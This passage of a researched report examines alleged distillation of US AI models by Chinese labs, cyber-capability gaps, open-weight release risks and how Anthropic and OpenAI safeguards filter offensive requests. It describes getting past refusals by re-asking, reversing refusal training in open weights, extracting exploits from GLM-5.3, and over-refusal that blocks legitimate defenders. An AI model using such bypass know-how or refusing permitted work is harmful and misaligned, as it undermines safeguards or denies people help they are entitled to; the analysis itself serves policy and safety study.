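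- *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) uses only text from the student and the candidate teachers, and can decline to name any of them. The researchers tested it on models descended from DeepSeek-R1's students, which other groups had since trained further. That is closer to a real investigation than a student fresh from the laboratory.

A provider can also mark its outputs in advance. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) slightly biases the word probabilities of the provider's model, and a student model trained on the resulting text picks up the bias. An investigator then calculates a p-value, the chance of finding at least that much bias in a student that never saw marked text. An investigator who flags only students with a p-value below 1% should wrongly flag at most 1% of those that never saw marked text. No other tracing method described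 here offers such a guarantee. But the method was tested on school mathematics problems, and it can't identify a student that learned from unmarked outputs.

#### Texts that read like Claude's

The most direct evidence about current Chinese models comes from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 34 models each wrote about 75 English texts, a mix of stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Five models, including some of the writers, then tried to name the laboratory behind each text. The three best judges, two versions of Claude and one of Gemini, correctly identified the laboratory for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Those three judges attributed at least 89% of the texts by the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude.

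That percentage alone would be weak evidence, because the judges often guessed a well-known laboratory when they didn't recognise a model. Across the other eight laboratories, the best judge was right only 35% of the time. Two judges also attributed most texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude, but cited few features that distinguish Claude's writing.

The judges found Claude's dry wit much more often in K3 and GLM-5.3 than in earlier Kimi and GLM models. Some also found much more frequent use of Claude's spaced dashes or its endings that return to the opening. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same change. The best judge had correctly named Moonshot as the developer for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of texts by K2.6, the two releases before K3. Such a sudden change looks more like the result of a new source of training data than of a gradual build-up of Claude's text on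 the web. Moonshot could have obtained that data directly from Claude, from a published dataset or from another model that had learned from Claude.

The judges also attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7 to GPT, which fits Elon Musk's admission that xAI trained on OpenAI's output.

However, the same study shows that prose style is a poor indicator of hacking ability. K3 and GLM-5.3 both write like Claude, yet one scores 32% on ExploitBench and the other 54%. The judges attributed most texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax's M3 to GPT, even though Anthropic accuses those two companies of the largest campaigns against Claude (28.8 million exchanges in Alibaba's case, according to Lawfare). Perhaps both companies mainly collected Claude's programming work, which would hardly affect how a model writes a short story. If so, a model could gain a great deal of coding skill from Claude without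 any sign of it in its prose.

The method also cannot test the allegation that Moonshot learned from Fable 5 in particular, because the best judge identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts written by models released in 2026.

### What dates and matching scores can show

Release dates alone don't show whether a Chinese model learned from a US model that performs as well and came out a few months earlier, because they also depend on how long each developer waits to release a finished model. According to Interconnects, Z.AI probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. For example, a US developer might finish a model and test it for three months before release. If a Chinese developer finishes an equally good model at the end of those three months and releases it at once, the measured lag is zero, although the Chinese developer was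 three months behind and may have copied nothing.

The longer record also shows no simple link between distillation and how far Chinese models trail US ones. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from SCSP, a US think tank that wants stronger action against distillation, compares the best models from each country on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The gap shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. The US agencies say the extraction has gone on since at least late 2024, so the gap tripled during much of the first year of the alleged campaigns. It might have grown even more without them. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark data cannot separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

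Some people have also drawn conclusions from how a Chinese model performs against the US models it allegedly learned from. After GLM-5.2 came out, researchers at the security company Graphistry, which had found it on a par with leading US models at investigating security incidents, suggested that it might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Similar performance doesn't establish distillation, because a well-trained competitor could also match the US models.

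Lebovic (2026) argues nearly the opposite about GLM-5.1, which critics say Z.AI distilled from Claude Opus 4.6. He considers its cybersecurity skill a counterexample to the accusers' common claim that a distilled model is always inferior to its teacher. A student that surpassed its teacher at hacking would probably have learned some of that skill elsewhere. But AISI found that even the next version, GLM-5.2, only matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks and did worse than it on a simulated network. GLM-5.1's lead may therefore not extend beyond the benchmarks Lebovic used.

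### Whether Claude's classifiers explain Kimi K3's weakness

The Decoder proposed that K3's uneven abilities suggest it was trained on Claude's answers. K3 comes close to the leading US models on general benchmarks but does far worse at writing exploits. Anthropic's safety classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but very few exploits. A model trained mainly on those answers would have the same imbalance.

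The Decoder cites as support that UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models without their system-level safeguards, and so measured skills that a lab could hardly have collected through an ordinary account. This shows that exploits would have been hard to obtain from Claude, but not what Moonshot trained K3 on.

Z.AI's comparison of several models provides better support. K3 scored 80.0% on CyberGym, where a model only has to trigger a known flaw, close to Fable 5's 83.8%, but it was 44 points behind the leading US models on ExploitBench. Triggering a flaw resembles debugging, which Claude does for any customer, but the classifiers should block requests for a complete browser exploit. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the safeguards on its Fable and Mythos models greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. It also mentions one case of illicit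 distillation involving a model of this class, so someone apparently did collect answers from one.

But Claude Opus 4.8, a US model, has the same imbalance. It scored 78.1% on CyberGym in Z.AI's comparison and 38.1% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July tests, where it was only about six points ahead of K3. Anthropic's public classifiers don't restrict what Anthropic can train its own models on. Unless Anthropic deliberately limited Opus 4.8's skill at exploits, the likelier explanation is that writing exploits is harder than triggering flaws and that models learn it later. If Moonshot trained K3 mainly on answers from Claude models at Opus 4.8's level, even unblocked answers couldn't have taught K3 to match Fable 5, which came out only 37 days before K3.

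GLM-5.3 is also a problem for the hypothesis. It writes as much like Claude as K3 does, but its ExploitBench score more than doubled in one release. If Claude's classifiers kept exploits out of Z.AI's training data, the company taught the model to write them another way, most likely through practice. According to an appendix by Desai and colleagues, Anthropic instead says that Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) distilled the cyber capabilities of several leading models for GLM-5.3. That accusation is more direct than those in Anthropic's February statement or the agencies' advisory, which don't list cyber work among the targets. If it is correct, the safeguards on those models did not prevent Z.AI from obtaining such answers, and the main premise of The Decoder's argument is wrong, at least for Z.AI.

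In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes K3 as somewhat brittle and thinks Moonshot may have tuned it to popular benchmarks in a way that harmed its performance elsewhere. Both his explanation and The Decoder's, that K3 lacked exploit data, predict a low score on exploits. But on unfamiliar tests unrelated to security, K3 should do poorly if Clark is right and well if it only lacked exploit data. The institutes' joint assessment covered only cyber tasks, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking but did much worse on CAISI's private programming test. That seems to fit Clark's explanation better than The Decoder's, though GLM-5.2 is a different model from K3.

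### Comparing the cyber lag with the general lag

If blocked answers had held Chinese models back, they should be further behind in hacking than in other areas. At first sight, they are only slightly further behind, if at all. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months in general capability since January. AISI estimated the lag in cyber capability at four to seven months.

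However, the two organisations used different tests and different models. Comparing two estimates by the same tester is safer. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber capability to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. By that measure, GLM-5.2 was closer to the US frontier in cyber capability than overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* suggests the opposite, with a general lag of four months in May and a cyber lag of six to seven months in October. CAISI's pair is better evidence because both figures describe one model at one time, whereas Epoch's cyber figure is for GLM-5.3, which did not exist when Epoch estimated the general lag.

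The choice of test matters at least as much as the difference between general and cyber lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and estimated GLM-5.2's general lag at 3.4 months, while CAISI estimated six. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, put open models 5.7 months behind in offensive cyber capability. That is longer than the first general estimate for GLM-5.2 and slightly shorter than CAISI's.

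All of these figures are for open-weight models other than K3, the model The Decoder was trying to explain. SCSP reports general scores of 158 for K3 and 163 for Fable 5 on Epoch's index. Epoch equates an 8-point gap with about four months, so K3's 5-point gap would be a lag of roughly two and a half months. On ExploitBench, K3 scored below GPT-5.5, which had come out about three months earlier, so its lag there is probably at least that long. It could be much longer, because the published scores don't show when a US model first reached K3's level. K3's results fit The Decoder's hypothesis slightly better than GLM-5.2's do, but the cyber comparison depends on a single benchmark.

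The comparison makes a very large gap unlikely, such as open-weight models being a year further behind in hacking than in general capability, but it could easily miss a gap of two or three months. Similar lags also would not show that US outputs contributed nothing. If training on Claude's programming transcripts improved both coding and hacking, both lags would shrink by similar amounts, and the difference between them would stay about the same.

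## Whether the Chinese models refuse offensive requests

A model's ability to write exploits helps an attacker only if the model complies with requests for them. The accusers warn that a distilled model may have the skills of the model it learned from without that model's safeguards. Recent Chinese models offer little resistance to offensive requests, but distillation is only one possible reason.

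### How the models responded to testers

When UK AISI / CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated company network. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so it could still have placed a safety classifier between the model and its users. Either Moonshot had no classifier that blocked this kind of work, or it had exempted the testers.

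DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, usually one that involved reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does without its source code). The testers got past these refusals by asking again, which can work because a language model's output is partly random. If a model refused a task 40% of the time and each attempt was independent, it would refuse three times in a row only about 6% of the time. V4-Pro is so cheap to run that the extra attempts would cost an attacker almost nothing.

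After Z.AI's two weeks of safety work on GLM-5.3, Anthropic's researchers were still able to get browser exploits out of it.

These results don't show whether the models would refuse an openly criminal request, such as one to break into a named hospital. A capture-the-flag challenge looks like a penetration tester's work, and helping with it is arguably the right response.

The results also don't show that US models would have refused the same tasks more often, since the institutes tested those models with system-level safeguards off. A fair comparison of refusals would test each model as customers receive it.

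### What a student model can copy

A student model learns its teacher's refusals only if they are in its training data. Suppose a laboratory collects 100,000 answers from Claude, 1,000 of which are refusals. If the laboratory keeps those 1,000, the student learns to decline similar requests. But the laboratory has a good reason to discard them, since a refusal doesn't teach the student how to do the task. The researchers who trained students on transcripts of security work kept only the successful attempts, which also removed the refusals.

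The answers collected from Claude may also include few refusals. According to Anthropic and the US agencies, the Chinese laboratories mainly wanted programming, tool use and reasoning, and Claude rarely has reason to refuse a request to fix a bug. A model trained on millions of such answers would learn little about which requests Claude refuses.

A student model doesn't inherit its teacher's classifiers or account monitoring, which may matter more than refusal training. Refusal training was presumably the only safeguard on the US models in the July tests, yet they completed most of the simulated attack. K3 might therefore have attacked the simulated network just as readily even if Moonshot had copied Claude's refusals perfectly.

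The student's developer can also add refusals. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Chinese developers work under strict content controls. They know how to add refusals because they have to keep their models away from politically sensitive subjects. Anthropic suspects that DeepSeek used Claude's answers to do this. If K3 helps with exploits, Moonshot may have given cyber refusals a low priority, or may not have wanted to turn away programmers and security staff with legitimate reasons to ask.

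Just Security refers to academic and industry research suggesting that distillation can erode safety alignment, the training that keeps a model within its developer's limits, but it gives no figures. It also describes extracted capabilities as "stripped of their safety constraints", which is misleading. Copying Claude's answers doesn't remove Claude's safeguards, and the model trained on those answers is a different one that may never have had any.

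Distillation could still weaken a student's existing refusals. Training on examples that all show a model complying will tend to make the student more compliant. A researcher could test this by measuring how often a student refuses before and after training on a teacher's answers. Training a second copy of the student on the same number of answers from another source would show whether any change came from that teacher or from further training in general. K3's behaviour alone can't show whether distillation eroded its safeguards or Moonshot never built them.

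### Why open release is permanent

The newsletter item *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot published K3's full weights, as promised, but under a restrictive licence. A licence won't stop criminals, though it can deter companies that fear being sued.

AISI explains that a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, ban accounts or repair its safeguards for everyone. If someone finds a prompt that gets around a hosted model's refusals, the developer can block it for all users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but anyone who has the old one can keep using it and pass it on. AISI therefore calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for highly cyber-capable models.

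AISI adds that anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. This doesn't require teaching the model to hack, because it already knows how.

The timing of a release matters for the same reason. AISI regards the capability lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. In July it estimated that defenders had four to seven months. Persuading a developer to withdraw a capable open-weight model after its release would not give defenders that time back.

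AISI also sees real benefits in open weights. An organisation can run the model itself, so a hospital or bank can check confidential code for flaws without sending any data to the provider. The organisation can also adapt the model to its tasks, and it pays only for computing. The provider can't change or discontinue a model the organisation depends on. Open weights also help outside researchers, including one of AISI's teams, do safety research that requires access to a model's parameters.

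AISI thinks no current method makes an open-weight release safe, but that using several together could reduce the risk. Developers can apply some of these methods during training, before they release the weights.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Instead of relying on refusals, Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced on 24 October 2026, less skilled at cyberattacks. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, cyber-related content and vulnerability-research tasks had ended up in the model's mid-training data and reinforcement-learning exercises. Mid-training is a stage between a model's initial training on general text and its final tuning. Moonshot removed the cyber material from both the data and the exercises and kept the general programming material.

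Moonshot tested the effect of these measures by comparing K3.1 Pro with a similar version that it had trained without them. It used an internal benchmark, xdev-bench-hard, in which a model must find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the unfiltered version scored 90.5%. The Indian Express reports that nobody has independently verified the results.

The filtering doubled the model's failure rate on this test, from 9.5% to 19.0%. On CAISI's scale, where a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, that would be a loss of about 140 points if all the problems were equally hard. But K3.1 Pro still solved 81% of the problems, so it can't have refused more than 19% of them. By Moonshot's account, it also did better than K3.

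So much skill probably remained for at least two reasons. First, programming and hacking overlap, so a model that keeps improving at programming will probably improve at hacking too. Second, Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, using large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Filtering mid-training data and later exercises would not remove what K3 had already learned about security from its initial training.

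IT之家 also reproduces a table in which Moonshot compares K3.1 Pro with competing models. These are its cyber results, in per cent:

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | xdev-bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 42.4 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 34.5 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 30.4 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | – | 85.7 |

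K3.1 Pro's ExploitBench score is more than twice the 32% that the UK and US institutes measured for K3 in July. Moonshot may have tested under more favourable conditions, so the exact difference is uncertain. If the figures are even roughly right, K3.1 Pro is far better at writing exploits than the model it replaced, even though Moonshot removed the cyber data.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company maintains that K3.1 Pro remains below the most advanced closed models, and its own table supports this. But this standard is weak because it lets each new open-weight model become more dangerous as long as closed models improve first. An attacker who can't get unrestricted use of GPT-6 Astra will care more about the best model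 he can download. K3.1 Pro leads GLM-5.3 by 20 points on ExploitBench, so it may have considerably extended the capability available in downloadable models. Its lead over other downloadable models is less clear, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat it on Moonshot's internal test.

Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, the deadline it had set itself, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release the next day. Outside testers can therefore check the ExploitBench score, although none appears to have published a result yet. They would also need the unfiltered version from Moonshot to check how much the filtering achieved.

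Restoring a missing skill is harder than restoring willingness, because the user has to supply the training that Moonshot left out. The licence allows users to modify and fine-tune the model, and the two conditions that Metro Libre describes are commercial ones for large businesses. The user might not need much training material, since a few hundred security transcripts were enough to improve a much smaller model in one of the experiments described earlier.

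The model's size is a greater obstacle. IT之家 puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, far too large for a single consumer graphics card. Training a model requires even more memory than running it. These memory requirements would stop most amateurs, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group that can rent the hardware.

Filtering also makes a model less useful for defence. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations secure their software, including old systems that few people examine. But filtering removes a skill from K3.1 Pro that defenders, like attackers, would use to find flaws in such systems. A defender who has the system owner's permission could reasonably object that a classifier or an identity check would have served him better, but neither would restrict people who download the weights.

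### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, eight days before Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Moonshot must have decided on the filtering earlier, because eight days is too short to filter the data, train a model of this size and compare two versions, but it may have known that rules were coming.

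Two of the entries concern hacking, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis:

- China would ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious code or alters it to avoid detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.
- Exporters would need a licence for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery that meets specified benchmarks.

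The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal attributes the milder treatment of vulnerability discovery to its dual use in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a commerce ministry spokesperson gave a reason for the controls that US officials could also have given, which is that non-state actors or malicious entities might use AI that autonomously writes and modifies malicious code to attack sensitive systems.

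The draft would do little about downloadable models, because the proposed AI controls exclude technology that has entered the public domain, for instance through open-source release. Once Moonshot has published a model's weights, further copying would apparently need no licence. The ministry also plans automatic licences for exports involving open-source AI. Akin lists these licences only for restricted technologies, so they would not help a developer who wanted to publish a tool on the prohibited list.

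A general model such as K3.1 Pro may not count as a prohibited tool even if it can write exploits. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to consider a system's technical performance, actual functions and intended use together. The proposals would not affect foreign customers who use a restricted model over the internet, because the ministry does not treat that as an export. The proposals regulate what is exported and how, and the published summaries mention no duty to make a model refuse offensive requests.

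K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, could fall under another entry. The draft would require a licence to export the core technology, including the weights, of models with at least 2 trillion parameters. According to The Straits Times, this threshold applies to models trained on "important data", a legal category of sensitive information, but Akin and *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) treat size as a separate criterion. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives companies an incentive to release large models before the rules become final.

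One part of the announcement has applied since 16 October and requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies before making them. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights to foreign users as an example of such an export. On that reading, Moonshot may have had to register the release of K3.1 Pro, but Akin considers the scope of the requirement unsettled.

The bans and licence requirements are not yet in force. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as proposals.

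## How the originating developers refuse offensive cyber requests

Suppose someone gives a US model the compiled program that runs an office router. He asks the model to find a flaw that would let him run commands without a password, and then to write an exploit for it. He may be the office's network administrator, a penetration tester or a criminal. A laboratory assembling a training set could send the same request. Anthropic and OpenAI have several safeguards that can keep such a request from getting a useful answer, mainly to stop attackers. These safeguards also limit what a student model can learn, because the laboratory can train it only on the answers it receives.

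### Training the model

OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, to refuse cyber requests that its policies forbid. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the training includes simulated tasks in which the model must act safely as well as answer safely. An agent that breaks into a router does harm even if its final message is harmless.

OpenAI tested these refusals with prompts that other models had written to trick earlier GPT models into helping. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison puts Sol at a disadvantage, because the prompts were aimed at models of its generation and older. But half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, and Astra must have refused at least 83% of those to reach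 91.5% overall. Because the prompts were deliberately difficult, these results don't show how often Astra would refuse the plainly worded router request.

Anthropic released its September model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the two have the same weights, and therefore the same refusal training, and differ only in the safeguards around the model. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious programming requests about as often as recent Claude models did, while still helping with dual-use security tasks. It was somewhat more willing than the previous release, Claude Opus 5, to accept claims of authorisation it could not check. A user who falsely claims to own a router may therefore get help that the model should refuse, which is a good reason not to rely on refusals alone.

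Anthropic also tried to limit Opus 5's offensive cyber skill itself by keeping cybersecurity tasks out of the model's training, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 found flaws in open-source software about as often as the restricted Mythos 5 (79% of attempts against 80%). But it built working exploits from known Firefox flaws in only 52% of attempts, against 88% for Mythos 5. Other differences between the two models may explain part of that gap. Much of the skill remained in Opus 5, as it did in Kimi K3.1 Pro after Moonshot's filtering.

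### Classifiers on the request and the answer

Anthropic screens Fable 5.1's traffic in two stages. First, a probe checks every conversation and flags any that seems to concern cybersecurity. The probe is a small classifier that runs on Fable 5.1's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained this screening model on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks from automated testers. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks in which Fable 5.1 works on its own, because it considers these the most likely route to widespread abuse.

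OpenAI's system similarly uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about cybersecurity. A second model then assigns each answer to a threat category and blocks the high-risk ones. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors Astra's activations while the model writes. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until another check has finished, so the user could receive only the beginning of an answer.

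What the classifiers should block is a separate question from how they work. When Anthropic made Fable 5 available again after a period offline, Anthropic published a list that divides cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block all requests |
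| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, moving through a network | Block requests until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing malware, responding to an incident | Allow requests, apart from false alarms |

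The router request asks for an exploit, so Fable 5 should block it no matter who sent it. Fable 5.1 follows nearly the same rules, except that anyone may now use it to look for flaws in source code. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which Anthropic says attackers do more often than defenders. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 describes the same rule. The office administrator's request would therefore break two rules, since he has only the compiled program and wants an exploit.

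Some of these boundaries depend on what other models can do. Anthropic wants to block Fable from finding flaws that widely available models can't find, but sees a benefit in letting it find and fix the rest. As downloadable models improve, including the Chinese ones, Anthropic will probably let Fable find more flaws. If a Chinese model improved through distillation, that would also loosen the restrictions on the US model it had learned from.

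Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers caught almost every harmful example in the company's own test set, which covers both prohibited and high-risk dual use. But the set contains only the kinds of harm that Anthropic thought to include. Outside tests are somewhat more independent. 10a Labs, a contractor, sent the model more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, and got useful information for only two, both dual-use. Testers have still got around safeguards at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither company expects its safeguards to be perfect.

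### The switch to a weaker model

On most of Anthropic's interfaces, when Fable 5.1's classifiers block a request, it goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5 hands over blocked requests in the same way in Claude.ai, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so it may also refuse the router request. But if the classifiers block a harmless question by mistake, the user will usually still get an answer.

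The classifiers fired consistently on Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Anthropic estimates that Fable 5.1 is almost exactly as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.8. The same model without safeguards, called Mythos 5.1, is far better. It produced a complete exploit in 222 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 50 for GLM-5.3. If Fable 5.1's safeguards work as Anthropic says, a laboratory with ordinary accounts can learn very little of that extra skill from direct answers about exploits.

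*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the discussion site LessWrong, says that Fable 5 always shows the user when Opus 4.8 has taken over. Anthropic had planned to alter some requests about building frontier AI models without telling the user, but dropped the plan within 48 hours after strong criticism. The notice helps an administrator by showing that a weaker model checked his code, but it also helps a laboratory pick out Opus 4.8's answers and decide whether to keep them.

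### Review of the account

OpenAI also looks at patterns across an account's requests. Repeated attempts to chain exploits or search for flaws on a large scale can lead to closer automated review and sometimes manual review. OpenAI may then tighten the blocking for that account, suggest that the user apply for verified access, restrict the most advanced cyber functions, or close the account. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each customer's requests, which lets OpenAI act against one customer without cutting off the whole business.

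Astra applies a second, stricter refusal boundary to accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, refusing most dual-use requests it would normally accept. Its response to a borderline request can therefore depend on the account's other requests. OpenAI admits that account-level enforcement is a "coarse tool" that will flag some useful defensive work. Anthropic also monitors use after the fact, but its published descriptions of Fable's safeguards include less detail about what happens to a flagged account.

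### Access for verified defenders

Both companies offer more access to people who can show who they are and what they are working on. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, began in June 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In August OpenAI split it into two tiers (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models with looser safeguards, for work such as finding flaws, reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red offers a model that OpenAI trained for security work, and its members may use it for offence (The Stack, *OpenAI rolls out new access levels for members of its AI*).

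OpenAI has measured how much difference Daybreak Blue makes. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed. A proof-of-concept exploit demonstrates that a flaw is real, and red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to test its defences.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, ordinary access | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
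| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

These completion rates count a task as failed whether the model lacked the skill or a safeguard stopped it. Astra completed 92% of the exploit tasks with Daybreak Blue, so lack of skill can explain only a small part of its failures with ordinary access. Daybreak Blue doesn't remove every restriction. Even with this access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of advanced cyber requests in a separate test.

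The office administrator would probably be refused on an ordinary account but helped once he had access to Daybreak Blue. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity but must also turn on stronger account security. OpenAI says it is restricting access for high-risk organisations and countries. A small group of testers got Astra's advanced cyber functions first, with wider access to follow through Daybreak Blue. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported at Astra's release that everyone else could use it only for defensive tasks such as secure code review.

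Anthropic offers several routes to its stronger cyber functions. Project Glasswing gives selected organisations its most capable models, including Mythos 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview this way in April, with classifiers that could flag an exchange but did not block it, according to *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of that model's system card. The Cyber Verification Program, which is for a wider group of professionals, began with the release of Opus 4.7, the model on which Anthropic first tried out its new cyber safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. In September Anthropic recommended Opus 5 to members of the programme and said that Mythos 5.1 would follow soon.

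Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code for flaws and suggest repairs for a person to review. Every customer of its enterprise service can use it. For this product, Anthropic relies on restricting the task as well as on knowing the customer, so a company can have the model look for weaknesses in its own code but cannot ask it for an exploit.

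Google similarly keeps the most cyber-capable configuration of Gemini 3.8 Flash behind a separate access tier, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* by the analyst firm Futurum Group.

Verification doesn't remove the risk of misuse. Someone who takes over an approved account gets its privileges, and an approved employee can go beyond the work they described. OpenAI lists both among the threats it plans for, so it keeps monitoring verified users.

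### What strict rules cost defenders

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. The Stack called some of OpenAI's security controls "annoying". Nothing in the router request shows whether its sender has permission, so a classifier that blocks it stops the administrator as well as the criminal. The block may affect the criminal less, since he can download GLM-5.3 and run it without a classifier. A company can't do this if its rules forbid Chinese models or it lacks the hardware to run them.

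Anthropic deliberately blocks some work that it considers harmless, because a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin catches more attacks that resemble ordinary work, but it also blocks more harmless work.

The blogger thezvi objects more specifically, in *Claude Opus 5*, that the rule against searching compiled programs for flaws favours companies that don't share their source code. Their customers can't use Claude to check software they depend on. A hospital with a vulnerable scanner, for example, seldom has the manufacturer's source code. Anthropic is probably right that this technique is more useful to attackers on the whole, but the rule also prevents the hospital from using Claude to find the scanner's flaws.

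Verified access is the companies' main answer, and it works best for defenders who apply before they need it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation, Hugging Face tried to respond with the ordinary commercial version of Claude, as Thezvi understands the reports, although Anthropic's programme could have given it an exemption. He blames Hugging Face for that, but his account is second-hand, and a company in the middle of an intrusion has little time to apply. A developer can also offer access without waiting for an application. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities access to Daybreak, technical help and up to $1 million in credits, according to its *Daybreak for frontline defenders*.

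The companies have also tried to reduce false alarms for everyone. Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, SecurityWeek reports. That forecast covers justified blocks as well as false alarms, and part of the reduction must come from allowing searches of source code. Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, so relaxing its safeguards is less risky. Fable 5.1 blocks considerably less defensive programming than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intends.

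### What the safeguards remove from a training set

For a laboratory that collects answers, all these layers work as a filter on its training data. Suppose it sends a US model 1,000,000 requests, of which 1% seek exploit work. The developer's classifier stops 95% of those and wrongly stops 0.5% of the harmless ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| Requests | Sent | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
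| Exploit work | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Harmless | 990,000 | 4,950 | 985,050 |

About a third of blocked requests are harmless, even though the false-alarm rate is only 0.5%, because harmless requests are far more common than exploit requests. The laboratory loses only one in 200 of its ordinary answers, while exploit work falls from 1% of the requests it sends to 0.05% of the answers it receives.

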